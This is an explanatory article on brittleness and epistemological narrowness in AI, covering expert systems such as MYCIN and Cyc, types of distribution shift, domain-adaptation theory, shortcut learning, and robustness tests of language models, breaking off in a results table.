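# Brittleness and Narrow Ways of Knowing in AI Systems

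## What the two criticisms of AI say

Brittleness and epistemological narrowness are two faults that critics find in artificial intelligence. A system is brittle if it loses much of its performance when conditions change in ways that a competent person would handle easily. Epistemological narrowness is the charge that AI's data, methods and definitions admit only some ways of knowing, and so leave out much of what people have learned and experienced. Computer scientists were already calling their own programs brittle in the 1980s, when AI worked quite differently from today, whereas the charge of narrowness comes mostly from philosophers, social scientists and scholars of Indigenous knowledge. Critics now often make both criticisms at once, as though one explained the other. That may be true, but checking it requires first distinguishing the two.

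### How a model learns from examples

Most AI systems today are built around a model, a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training rather than by hand. Suppose a company wants a model that sorts photographs of wheat leaves into healthy and diseased. It collects several thousand photographs, and a plant pathologist labels each one. The parameters start at random values, so the first outputs are no better than guesses. A training program runs a small batch of photographs through the model, compares the outputs with the pathologist's labels and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once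 and moves on to the next batch. After many thousands of rounds, the outputs mostly agree with the labels. Nobody has written down what a diseased leaf looks like. The parameters instead encode whatever regularities in the photographs helped to lower the loss, whether or not a pathologist would recognise them.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text by the same procedure. The input is a stretch of writing and the correct label is the next word, so nobody has to label the data. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, complained that this trains a system to be plausible but not necessarily correct. Developers have since relied more on a further stage of training, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and the training program reinforces whatever succeeded. The complaint therefore fits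 newer models less well than those of 2023.

The training distribution is the range of cases that a system learned from and how often each kind occurred. For the wheat model, it might be photographs from three farms in one dry summer. Before releasing the model, the company tests it on photographs held back from training, to check that it hasn't merely memorised its examples. If the model labels 970 of 1,000 held-back photographs correctly, the company can infer that it will get about 97% of further photographs right, give or take a percentage point, but only if those photographs are drawn in the same way.

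Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 in every 100 photographs show dry leaves and 5 show wet ones, and that the model is right 99% of the time on dry leaves but only 60% of the time on wet ones. Its overall score is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 97%, which largely hides the weakness on wet leaves. If a farm in a rainy district then uses the model where 80 in every 100 leaves are wet, the score falls to 0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.60, or about 68%, even though the model is unchanged and the original test was honest. A pathologist would simply have wiped the leaves dry before examining them. The 97% also does not measure how the model performs on frosted leaves, which appeared in neither the training photographs nor the test. Any such difference between the training distribution and the cases met in use is called a distribution shift, and there are several kinds.

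### Where the word "brittle" came from

The first programs to be called brittle were expert systems, which spread through industry in the 1980s. They did not learn from examples. Instead, programmers questioned specialists and wrote down rules of the form "if this, then that". They deliberately limited each program to one subject, and Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that such programs often succeeded because of that narrow focus.

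MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about the patient's age and symptoms, the suspected organisms and the laboratory results, and then recommended antibiotics. According to *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984), MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease when used as intended. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, nevertheless used it as his main example of a fault shared by nearly all expert systems. They lacked the ordinary knowledge that any person has, which made them "brittle". McCarthy meant that they were difficult to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and that they usually did not recognise their own limitations.

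McCarthy's argument began from the list of things that MYCIN's variables could stand for. The list included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients were missing, in a sense, because the program collected facts about one patient at a time and never compared two. It also had no rule connecting an infection with the possibility that the patient would die during treatment. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, McCarthy's example, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of fluid loss long before then.

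How much this mattered depended on who was using the program. McCarthy conceded that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. An audience member pressed the point in the question session printed with McCarthy's *Common Sense Reasoning* (1984), a later part of the same lecture. The answer was that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. A brittle program may do no harm with an alert user but be lethal when it runs unattended.

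The lasting image of brittleness comes from Lenat and Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They wrote that an expert system operates on a high plateau of competence and falls off steeply when it reaches the edge of its knowledge. People fall too, but their plateau is broader and their fall gentler because they have layers of more general knowledge underneath. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on experience with the manufacturer's other products, then on switching it off and on, and finally on hitting it. A program for diagnosing skin disease has nothing to fall back on, and might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body.

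Douglas Lenat had by then set out to build the missing layers with the Cyc project, which began in 1984 and aimed to write down common sense by hand in a form that a computer could reason with. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) explained the need for it with a rule that a medical expert might plausibly enter into an expert system: if the doctor asks the patient "do you have x?" and the answer is yes, conclude that the patient has x. The rule looks sensible to a human reader, who already knows what doctors, patients and interviews are. The terms are empty labels to the program, so the rule might as well be "if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, then F002(B,C) follows". The rule fails when a patient lies about drug use, and somebody then has to patch it.

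Cyc would have handled the case by tying the labels to general knowledge. An interview question is a kind of query, which is a kind of communication. According to Cyc's entry, communication requires that the listener can understand the speaker and that the speaker wants to convey the message. Answering also involves remembering, which requires an accurate memory. Without anyone having to foresee each exception, the program could negate these requirements to list ways the rule might fail: the patient did not understand the question, did not want to tell the truth, or misremembered.

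Entering all that general knowledge took a great deal of labour. The plan was to encode some 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with every unstated fact a reader needs to understand them, and then have 10 to 50 people add about 30,000 more by copying and editing. By 1995 the work had taken a person-century, and Lenat's *CYC* (1995) counted about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written axioms. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) put the total at roughly 30 million assertions, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, and judged that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Lenat did not give up the diagnosis. In 2016 he told MIT Technology Review, in *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, that excelling at chess or Go was very different from holding long conversations on which human lives might depend. His 2023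 paper with Marcus still maintained that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine a language model with explicit knowledge of Cyc's kind. Language models now hold long conversations without Cyc's hand-written axioms, which is strong evidence against Cyc as a cure. It is still an open question whether the models have the general knowledge that Lenat thought a system needs to fall back on, or are only competent over a much wider range of subjects.

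John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed that programs should overcome brittleness by learning. His 1986 chapter "Escaping Brittleness" applied general-purpose learning methods to systems of rules. Forrest and Mitchell (2016) describe how these "classifier systems" worked. A large population of if-then rules competes to respond to each situation. When a response earns a reward, the rule behind it grows stronger and passes part of its gain back to the earlier rules that made the response possible. A second process recombines successful rules into new ones. Over time the population develops broad rules for ordinary cases and more specific ones for exceptions, while untried rules serve as hypotheses about what to do in new circumstances. Holland thought any adaptive system had to cope with "perpetual novelty". In a 1986 passage quoted in Bull and Kovacs's *Foundations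 of Learning Classifier Systems*, he and his colleagues promised learning without the brittleness of most expert systems.

The field eventually followed Holland in preferring learning to hand-written rules, though mostly with other methods. McCarthy was sceptical of learning. He told the 1984 audience that programs had learned from experience since the 1950s, but only by finding good values for numerical parameters. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which could not be made to play in some desirable ways by any setting of its parameters. Today's models also learn by setting numerical parameters, but they have billions of them, enough that some setting exists for an enormous variety of behaviour, so this part of the objection has lost most of its force. The training examples still determine which setting the learning procedure finds, so a learned model is more likely to fail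 in situations where it had few examples, whereas an expert system failed in situations its rule-writers had not foreseen.

### Two ways of knowing the same soil

The other criticism relies on the term epistemology, which means the theory of what counts as knowledge and how people gain it, check it and pass it on. The term can also mean a particular community's answer to those questions, such as the epistemology of laboratory chemists or of a fishing village.

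An agronomist and a farmer can both know the soil of the same field, but in different ways. The agronomist sends a bag of soil to a laboratory, which measures its acidity, phosphorus and organic matter. The farmer, who has worked the field for thirty years, crumbles and smells a handful and remembers which corner stays wet into April. The laboratory checks its results by repeating the measurements, while the farmer checks by the next harvest. The laboratory's figures can be sent to a stranger on another continent, but an apprentice learns the feel for the soil by working beside the farmer, who probably could not put all of it into words. The laboratory can measure phosphorus levels that the farmer cannot feel, but one bag of soil will not reveal the wet corner that the farmer knows about.

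McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), another part of the lecture on expert systems, gives a similar example set indoors. If someone knocks a glass of water off a podium, everyone expects it to smash almost at once and knows that people ten feet away will stay dry. Equations for falling bodies and fluid flow describe the same event, but nobody in the room has the measurements to use them or the time to solve them before jumping out of the way. McCarthy wrote that the two kinds of knowledge overlap in subject but differ "epistemologically", and that scientific knowledge depends on everyday knowledge because we use common sense to understand what an equation is about.

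*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) describes skill as a progression from following rules to responding directly to a situation, based on what happened in many earlier ones. Ironically, by that description a trained model acquires its abilities more like the farmer than like someone reading a laboratory manual. Unlike the farmer, though, the model learns from what people have recorded rather than from the field itself.

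### Three senses of "narrow"

Engineers have long called a system narrow when it does only one job, as MYCIN did. Critics who call chatbots narrow mean one of three other things, since chatbots will discuss almost anything. Evidence for one of the three is not automatically evidence for the others.

They may mean that a system gives few of the valid answers to a question. Suppose there are ten sound answers to how to improve heavy clay soil, depending on the place, and people ask a chatbot a thousand times but only ever get three of them. None of the replies is wrong, but the system's epistemic coverage, the share of all valid answers that it gives, is 30%. The other seven may still be in the training data, and a different way of drawing answers from the model might produce them.

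Or they may mean that parts of human experience are missing from the data. Nobody wrote down what the farmer learned in thirty years with one field, so it isn't in any data set, and further questioning can't get it out of a model.

The more far-reaching criticism is that AI developers count only some kinds of knowing as knowledge. Even if the farmer writes everything down and the text goes into the training data, developers who mark the model's answers solely against laboratory results have decided in advance that the farmer's knowledge is anecdote until a laboratory confirms it. More data will not change this, because the restriction is in how the answers are marked. *Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024) makes this criticism of AI engineering in general.

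### Brittleness, ignorance, bias and error

Some failures of AI systems come from missing knowledge rather than brittleness, though critics sometimes use "brittleness" for any failure. When a user named a bacterium that scientists had identified only after MYCIN was finished, the program printed "unrecognized response". A physician who had never heard of the organism would have done no better. The cholera case was brittleness, because MYCIN had a rule that applied but produced a confident and useless recommendation in a situation that any doctor could have managed.

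Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, and it can occur without any change in conditions. A program that scores job applications and marks down equally good candidates from one district is biased, even if it does so consistently and on the same kind of applications it learned from. Plain error has no pattern and occurs in ordinary cases, such as one wrong answer in a thousand routine multiplications.

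When Lenat and Marcus called language models brittle in 2023, they used the word a little differently, to describe mistakes that no person would make. ChatGPT had told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether Romeo dies during the play, it replied that there was no way to know. They distinguished brittleness from untrustworthiness, as when the system cited an invented journal article to a physician, and from instability, for which they cited a study by Chen and colleagues (2023). That study found that language models' ability to tell prime numbers from composite ones could change from one month to the next. The Romeo exchange and the invented article are anecdotes about a system that newer ones have replaced, and they don't show how common such lapses were. The Romeo case does show that a change in wording can be enough to cause a failure,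 even when the question concerns the same fact about the same play.

An odd mistake can suggest that a system is brittle, but oddness is hard to measure. A more reliable test is to compare how far a change lowers the system's score with how far it lowers a competent person's. If the wheat model falls from 99% on dry leaves to 60% on wet ones, while a pathologist falls only from 97% to 95%, the model is brittle on wet leaves. If both fall to 60%, wet leaves are hard for anyone to diagnose.

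## What it means to be outside the training distribution

To describe exactly what changed between training and use, statisticians write x for an input and y for its correct answer, such as a photograph of a leaf and a plant pathologist's diagnosis. The training cases come from a probability distribution P, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of x and y. The cases met in use come from another distribution, Q. A distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. This definition doesn't depend on the model, so the size of a shift doesn't determine how much it harms the model's performance. A shift is a property of whole distributions, whereas "out-of-distribution" describes a single case that was rare or absent in P.

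### Changes in inputs, in answers and in what connects them

P is the product of the frequency of each input, P(x), and the probability of each answer given that input, P(y | x). It is also the product of the frequency of each answer, P(y), and the probability of each input given that answer, P(x | y). The three standard types of shift differ in which of these quantities change.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (which statisticians call covariates) changes, but P(y | x) does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks very little like the training images.

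In a label shift, the answers become more or less frequent, but the cases with each answer look the same as before. Disease is the usual example, because a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. Suppose 90% of people with a certain disease cough, as do 10% of people without it. If 1% of a clinic's patients have the disease, then out of 1,000 patients, 9 have it and cough, and 99 cough for some other reason, so a coughing patient has about an 8% chance of having the disease. During an outbreak in which 20% have it, those numbers become 180 and 80, and the chance rises to 69%. A model that learned before the outbreak to classify coughing patients as free of the disease would now be wrong about most of them.

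In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray that a radiologist would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia might count as COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes the same problem for language models when slang turns a word of complaint into a word of praise.

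Strictly speaking, P(y | x) changes in a label shift too, since the same cough now indicates a different chance of illness. But the change follows from the new frequencies of illness, which the clinic can work out without diagnosing anyone. If 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones cough, and 26% of all patients now cough, then the share who are ill, s, satisfies 0.90s + 0.10(1 − s) = 0.26, which gives s = 20%. Developers can do the same calculation with a classifier's outputs if they know how often it errs on each answer and no new answers have appeared.

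No such calculation works for concept shift in general. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks it as the hardest type of shift for any system that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and could take any form. The textbook chapter gives an extreme example in which everyone agrees overnight to call cats dogs and dogs cats. Every answer is then wrong, but nobody could detect this from the photographs, because they haven't changed. No learning method can therefore handle every possible shift, and any method for coping with shift has to assume something about how P and Q are related.

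Sometimes using the model causes the shift. If a bank found that borrowers in Oxford shoes repaid their loans more often than borrowers in trainers, and began lending on that basis, applicants would soon all wear Oxfords. Changing shoes would not make them more likely to repay, so the shoes would no longer predict repayment.

### New proportions and new kinds of case

The wheat model's fall from 97% to 68% involved only dry and wet leaves, both of which it had seen in training. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this pattern, in which familiar groups occur in new proportions, as sub-population shift. It is the easiest kind to reason about. Take a classifier that is right on 95% of cases in group A and 60% of cases in group B. If A makes up a share w of the cases, then

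accuracy = 0.95w + 0.60(1 − w)

The same classifier scores 91.5% on a 90/10 mix of A and B and 70.5% on a 30/70 mix. Each shift of ten percentage points from A to B lowers its accuracy by 3.5 points. As long as its accuracy within each group holds, the score can't fall below 60%, which is its accuracy on B. A company that had measured the two groups separately could have predicted the loss before releasing the system.

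It could also retrain the classifier for the new mix by giving some examples more weight. An example's weight is usually its group's share in use divided by that group's share in training. Here that is 0.30/0.90 = 1/3 for A and 0.70/0.10 = 7 for B, so each B example counts 21 times as much as each A example.

Suppose that a fifth of the cases in use belong to a group C that never appeared in training, while the rest are still split 30/70. Groups A and B contribute 0.8 × 70.5%, or 56.4 points, to the overall accuracy. Group C can add anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so the total lies between 56.4% and 76.4%. The training data cannot narrow this range, because the training set would be the same whether the classifier was right or wrong about every C. Reweighting also fails, because the weight for C would be 0.20 divided by zero.

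The set of cases that a distribution can produce is called its support. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove the general version of the point about C, that the training distribution leaves the relation between input and answer arbitrary where Q reaches outside the support of P. To address this, they pair cases in use with nearby training cases and measure how far the answers differ within each pair. They can then put a limit on the model's error, provided that its outputs change only gradually from one input to the next. But measuring these differences requires labelled examples from the new conditions, which a developer may not have when those conditions are really unfamiliar.

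### An experiment that measured both

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, distinguish density generalization, which is handling new proportions of cases within the training distribution's support, from support generalization, which is handling cases outside it. To measure the two separately, they needed to know everything a model had been trained on. They built a miniature programming language in which every program is a formula in one variable, using the four arithmetic operations and functions such as sine, logarithm and square root. With at most six operations per formula, they could list about 7 million programs. They gave a small language-model-style network 1,000 input-output pairs, and it had to write a formula that matched them.

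The researchers placed every program on a behaviour map, where programs with similarly shaped graphs lie close together, and on a structure map, where programs with similarly built formulas lie close together. For the density experiment, they drew three training sets of a million programs each, one spread evenly over behaviours, one spread evenly over structures, and one chosen for variety in both. They tested the model trained on each set on unseen programs drawn in all three ways. The figures are the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

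| Training set varied in | Test varied in behaviour | Test varied in structure | Test varied in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 30.5% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| Structure | 13.2% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Both | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

The model trained for varied behaviour had the best score of all on its own kind of test, but its score fell by about two thirds on the other two. A difference in difficulty doesn't explain the drop, because the model trained for variety in both scored about 19% on all three tests.

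In the support experiment, Voigt and colleagues trained a model only on programs from the 80% nearest the centre of a map, then tested it on unseen programs from that region and from the outer 20%. When the outer programs had unfamiliar behaviour, the model solved 13.1% in both regions. When they had unfamiliar structure, its score fell from 18.8% in the inner region to 13.0% in the outer one. The 30% drop highlighted in the paper is this relative loss, about six percentage points.

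So a change of proportions alone hurt performance more here than a complete absence of similar training cases. This is consistent with the argument about group C, which was only that the data guarantee nothing about C. A model may still do well on cases outside the support if it has learned something that happens to carry over, and in this experiment the pieces of a formula carried over to new behaviours, though only to a limited extent. On tests unlike their training sets, the models tended to solve problems that were closer to some training program than the ones they failed. Larger models did better everywhere, but the gap for unfamiliar structures did not close.

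The models were tiny, with two to eight layers, and each was trained for a day or less on one graphics processor. They also wrote their answers directly, whereas the strongest current systems work through intermediate steps first. The experiment is good evidence that performance on the two kinds of generalization can differ, but it gives little indication of how large either loss would be in a commercial system.

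### What theory can guarantee

Learning theorists have tried to put a ceiling on the error a model can make under new conditions. The best-known result is due to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers that choose between two answers, and it assumes that the developer has labelled cases from P but only unlabelled inputs from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in a given class satisfies

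error in use ≤ error under P + ½D + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The error under P is the ordinary test error, which the developer can estimate from held-back cases.

D, the divergence, measures how much the two sets of inputs differ for this class of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate on inputs from P and at some rate on inputs from Q, and ½D is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. If two classifiers agree on nearly all the training inputs but disagree on 30% of the new ones, the training data can't determine which is right about the new ones, so the bound has to allow for about 30 percentage points of extra error. Measuring D requires no labels. A developer can estimate a closely related quantity by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The less accurate that classifier is, the more alike the two sets are.

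The square-root term accounts for the developer having only samples from each distribution. Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. For a very simple class with v = 10, and with δ = 0.05, the term is 0.57 with 10,000 inputs and 0.07 with a million. For a large neural network, the VC dimension is so large that this term alone usually exceeds 1, which makes the bound uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

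Finally, λ is the lowest sum of the errors under P and Q that any single classifier in the class could achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well under both sets of conditions, and learning from the old cases is a poor way to prepare for the new ones. With a test error of 3%, ½D at 10%, a sampling term of 7% and λ at 4%, the bound is 24%, and the actual error in use could be anything up to that.

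Nobody can measure λ without labelled cases from Q. If the labels for cats and dogs are swapped, the inputs stay the same and D is zero, but a classifier that was wrong on 3% of the old cases is wrong on 97% of the new ones. The two errors add up to 1 for every classifier, so λ is 1 and the bound permits any error. The theorem is still true, but a developer who assumed that λ was small would have no warning of the failure. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are relative to the best joint classifier. An absolute bound would need stronger assumptions about how the two sets of data are related.

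*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that even if the inputs are similar and the correct answer for every input stays the same, success is not guaranteed unless λ is small, meaning that some classifier in the class does well on both distributions. A small λ and unchanging answers do not guarantee success either if the inputs are too different. These results hold for any learning method that has no labelled cases from the new conditions. Ben David, Lu and colleagues also showed that reweighting can greatly improve learning on one task and badly damage it on another, even though the two tasks look identical in the data available for training.

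### When the training data are most of the web

All of this assumes that somebody can describe P. Researchers outside the leading AI companies cannot do so for the language models that matter most, because the companies keep their training data secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 for openness and found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of the fall may reflect new criteria and newly added companies, but some developers had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. Training data was among the most opaque topics. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether a test was out-of-distribution.

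Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but they have had limited effect so far. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no EU summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although small open-source teams had written good ones. OpenAI has published a disclosure under the Californian law, which took effect in January 2026. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the disclosure as a list of broad sources such as public web pages, licensed data sets, synthetic data and user data. A researcher could not use that list to tell whether a particular puzzle had been in the training data.

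When a model's training data is secret, researchers use indirect evidence to judge whether a test falls outside it. One approach is to choose a subject that is rare on the public web. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) did this by counting public code repositories for obscure programming languages. Another is to compare a test with the training data of models whose developers publish it. *OODBench* (2026), a test of systems that interpret images, estimates that at least 90% of open models have no more than a 5% overlap with a related set of images. This supports calling the test images out-of-distribution for open models, but applying the conclusion to closed models requires assuming that their training data is similar.

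The surest way to know that an input is outside a model's training distribution is to train the model from scratch. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), Voigt and colleagues trained a model on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then tested it on text with a chosen percentage of the words misspelled. They could be confident that typos were new to the model, and they could control how far the text departed from its training data. However, their model was a toy. A model trained on the web has already seen many typos, so the same test would not be out-of-distribution for it.

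Even with access to the training data, it can be hard to say whether a case is outside the training distribution, because the answer depends on how one describes the case. The data may not include a request for a sonnet about descaling a kettle, but it certainly includes sonnets and advice about kettles, and if the request is described as "a poem about a household chore", there are probably thousands of examples. In Voigt and colleagues' experiment, the same program could be well outside the training set in its behaviour but well inside it in its structure, and only unfamiliar structure hurt the model. The divergence D also depends on the type of classifier used. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a pair of data sets for which two types of classifier give drastically different values.

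Distance from the training data is also a matter of degree. Voigt and colleagues argue that once training data reach the scale of the internet, almost any benchmark problem closely resembles an example in them, and that much apparent reasoning may be filling in between known examples. That is plausible, but they measured distances among formulas with six operations, and nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can make the same measurement for those models. When a model solves a supposedly new problem, its training data may therefore have contained something similar. Failure is just as ambiguous, since the problem may have been unfamiliar or simply hard. Giving the same problem to people, or to the same model in a more familiar form, can help show whether unfamiliarity or difficulty caused the failure.

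## Why a system that tests well can fail in use

A distribution shift lowers a model's score only if the model relies on something that the shift changes. A test on cases drawn the same way as the training data can't show what the model relies on.

### Learning the grass instead of the cow

Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, in which 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A rule that uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, gets 475 of each animal right, a score of 95%. It will score about the same on new photographs taken in the same places. If someone swaps grass and sand in every photograph, the rule is right only about the 25 cows and 25 camels that were exceptions before, and its score falls to 5%. That is far worse than tossing a coin, because the rule still depends on the link between animal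 and background, which has now reversed.

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar tests but does not track what the task is about. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many seemingly unrelated AI failures came from shortcuts. Image classifiers of the time failed to recognise cows on beaches, and one labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

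A model can learn a shortcut only if the data contain one, and natural data often do, since cows do graze on grass. The model tends to learn the shortcut because a green background is easier to detect than the shape of an animal seen from any angle. Once it has learned the background, 950 of the 1,000 photographs add little to the loss, so further training does little to teach it about animals. A large model can memorise the other 50. The held-back photographs contain the same link between animal and background, so the model passes its test, and nobody notices the shortcut until the animals appear against other backgrounds.

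In a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners, so either shape or location was enough to separate them perfectly. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons could appear anywhere. More pictures of the same kind would not have helped, because location would have given the right answer for those too.

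### Equal scores from different models

The cow photographs included 50 exceptions to the background rule, but the star and moon pictures included none. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied what happens when the training data fit more than one rule. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-back data. The model the developer gets may then depend on something arbitrary, such as the random starting values of its parameters.

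D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two parameters: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.2 whether β = 0.3 and D = 10 or β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both settings fit the early case counts equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected if D = 10, and less than 5% if D = 2. They showed that the forecast can depend on the value of D at which the fitting program starts its search.

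They then trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, 24 times as large. A developer could not have used the ordinary scores to pick the copies that handled pixelation best, because the two sets of scores were barely related.

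Still, the average loss of 56 points is much larger than the differences between copies, so chance explains only a small part of this brittleness, most of which the 50 copies share. D'Amour and colleagues consider such experiments a conservative check, because changing the random numbers explores only a few of the models that would fit the data.

Differences between copies of a model matter more when a hospital has to rely on just one. The same researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' results varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two of the copies gave about equally reliable probabilities on familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the new type.

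### The X-rays that gave away their hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the best-documented cases of a medical AI model relying on a shortcut. The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at each of the other two. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

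A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-back X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. AUC measures how often a pneumonia case is ranked above a pneumonia-free X-ray. The combined figure can be higher than both because most of the combined pairs match a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free X-ray from NIH, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank those correctly. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

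A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right about more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame, but most parts of the image also indicated the hospital. This showed that the pneumonia detector had access to information about the hospital, but didn't establish that it used it.

Zech and colleagues assembled new training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the detector scored 0.739 on held-back X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia but only 0.1% of the NIH patients did, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Only the link between hospital and disease had changed,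 so the detector must have exploited it to gain those 0.16 points. The loss in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. The original network, trained on both hospitals, did no worse in Indiana than networks trained on one. The clearest harm was that its test score of 0.931 greatly overstated how well it would perform elsewhere.

Later work found the same problem in other collections of X-rays and showed that the obvious remedies are unreliable. Collecting more data can make a model worse. *When More is Less* (Compton and Zhang, 2023) combined four public collections and found that, in 43% of the settings tried, adding a second hospital's X-rays lowered accuracy on the group that the model served worst. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reported that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut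 that also works there, and attributed most of the performance of typical COVID-19 detectors to shortcuts.

A poor result at another hospital does not prove that a model relied on a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* trained models on medical images with parts hidden. Models trained without the relevant part of the body scored close to chance on outside data, as expected if they relied on shortcuts, but models trained on only the relevant part often did too.

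Models that read microscope slides of tissue have a similar weakness. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), researchers could identify which medical centre a slide came from with 93–99% accuracy, using the model's internal representation of the slide, for nine of the ten models tested. In July 2026, *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) still found no model that was robust on every kind of sample. But developers can reduce this kind of shortcut once they know what to look for. By November, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) had shown that further training to counter differences in stains and scanners improved robustness across hospitals for every model tested, with little loss in telling tissue types apart.

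### Language models under altered questions

Language models learn from much more varied data than a pneumonia detector does, which should make any one shortcut less useful to them. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four of them on altered versions of 100 grade-school arithmetic problems. A language model rewrote each problem in several ways and at up to five levels of severity, and automatic checks discarded about a fifth of the rewrites, leaving 4,473 tests. Six kinds of change did not affect the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, weighted towards the most heavily altered problems.

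| Change to the problem | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Rewording | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| New layout | 99% | 95% | 81% | 73% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Padding | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

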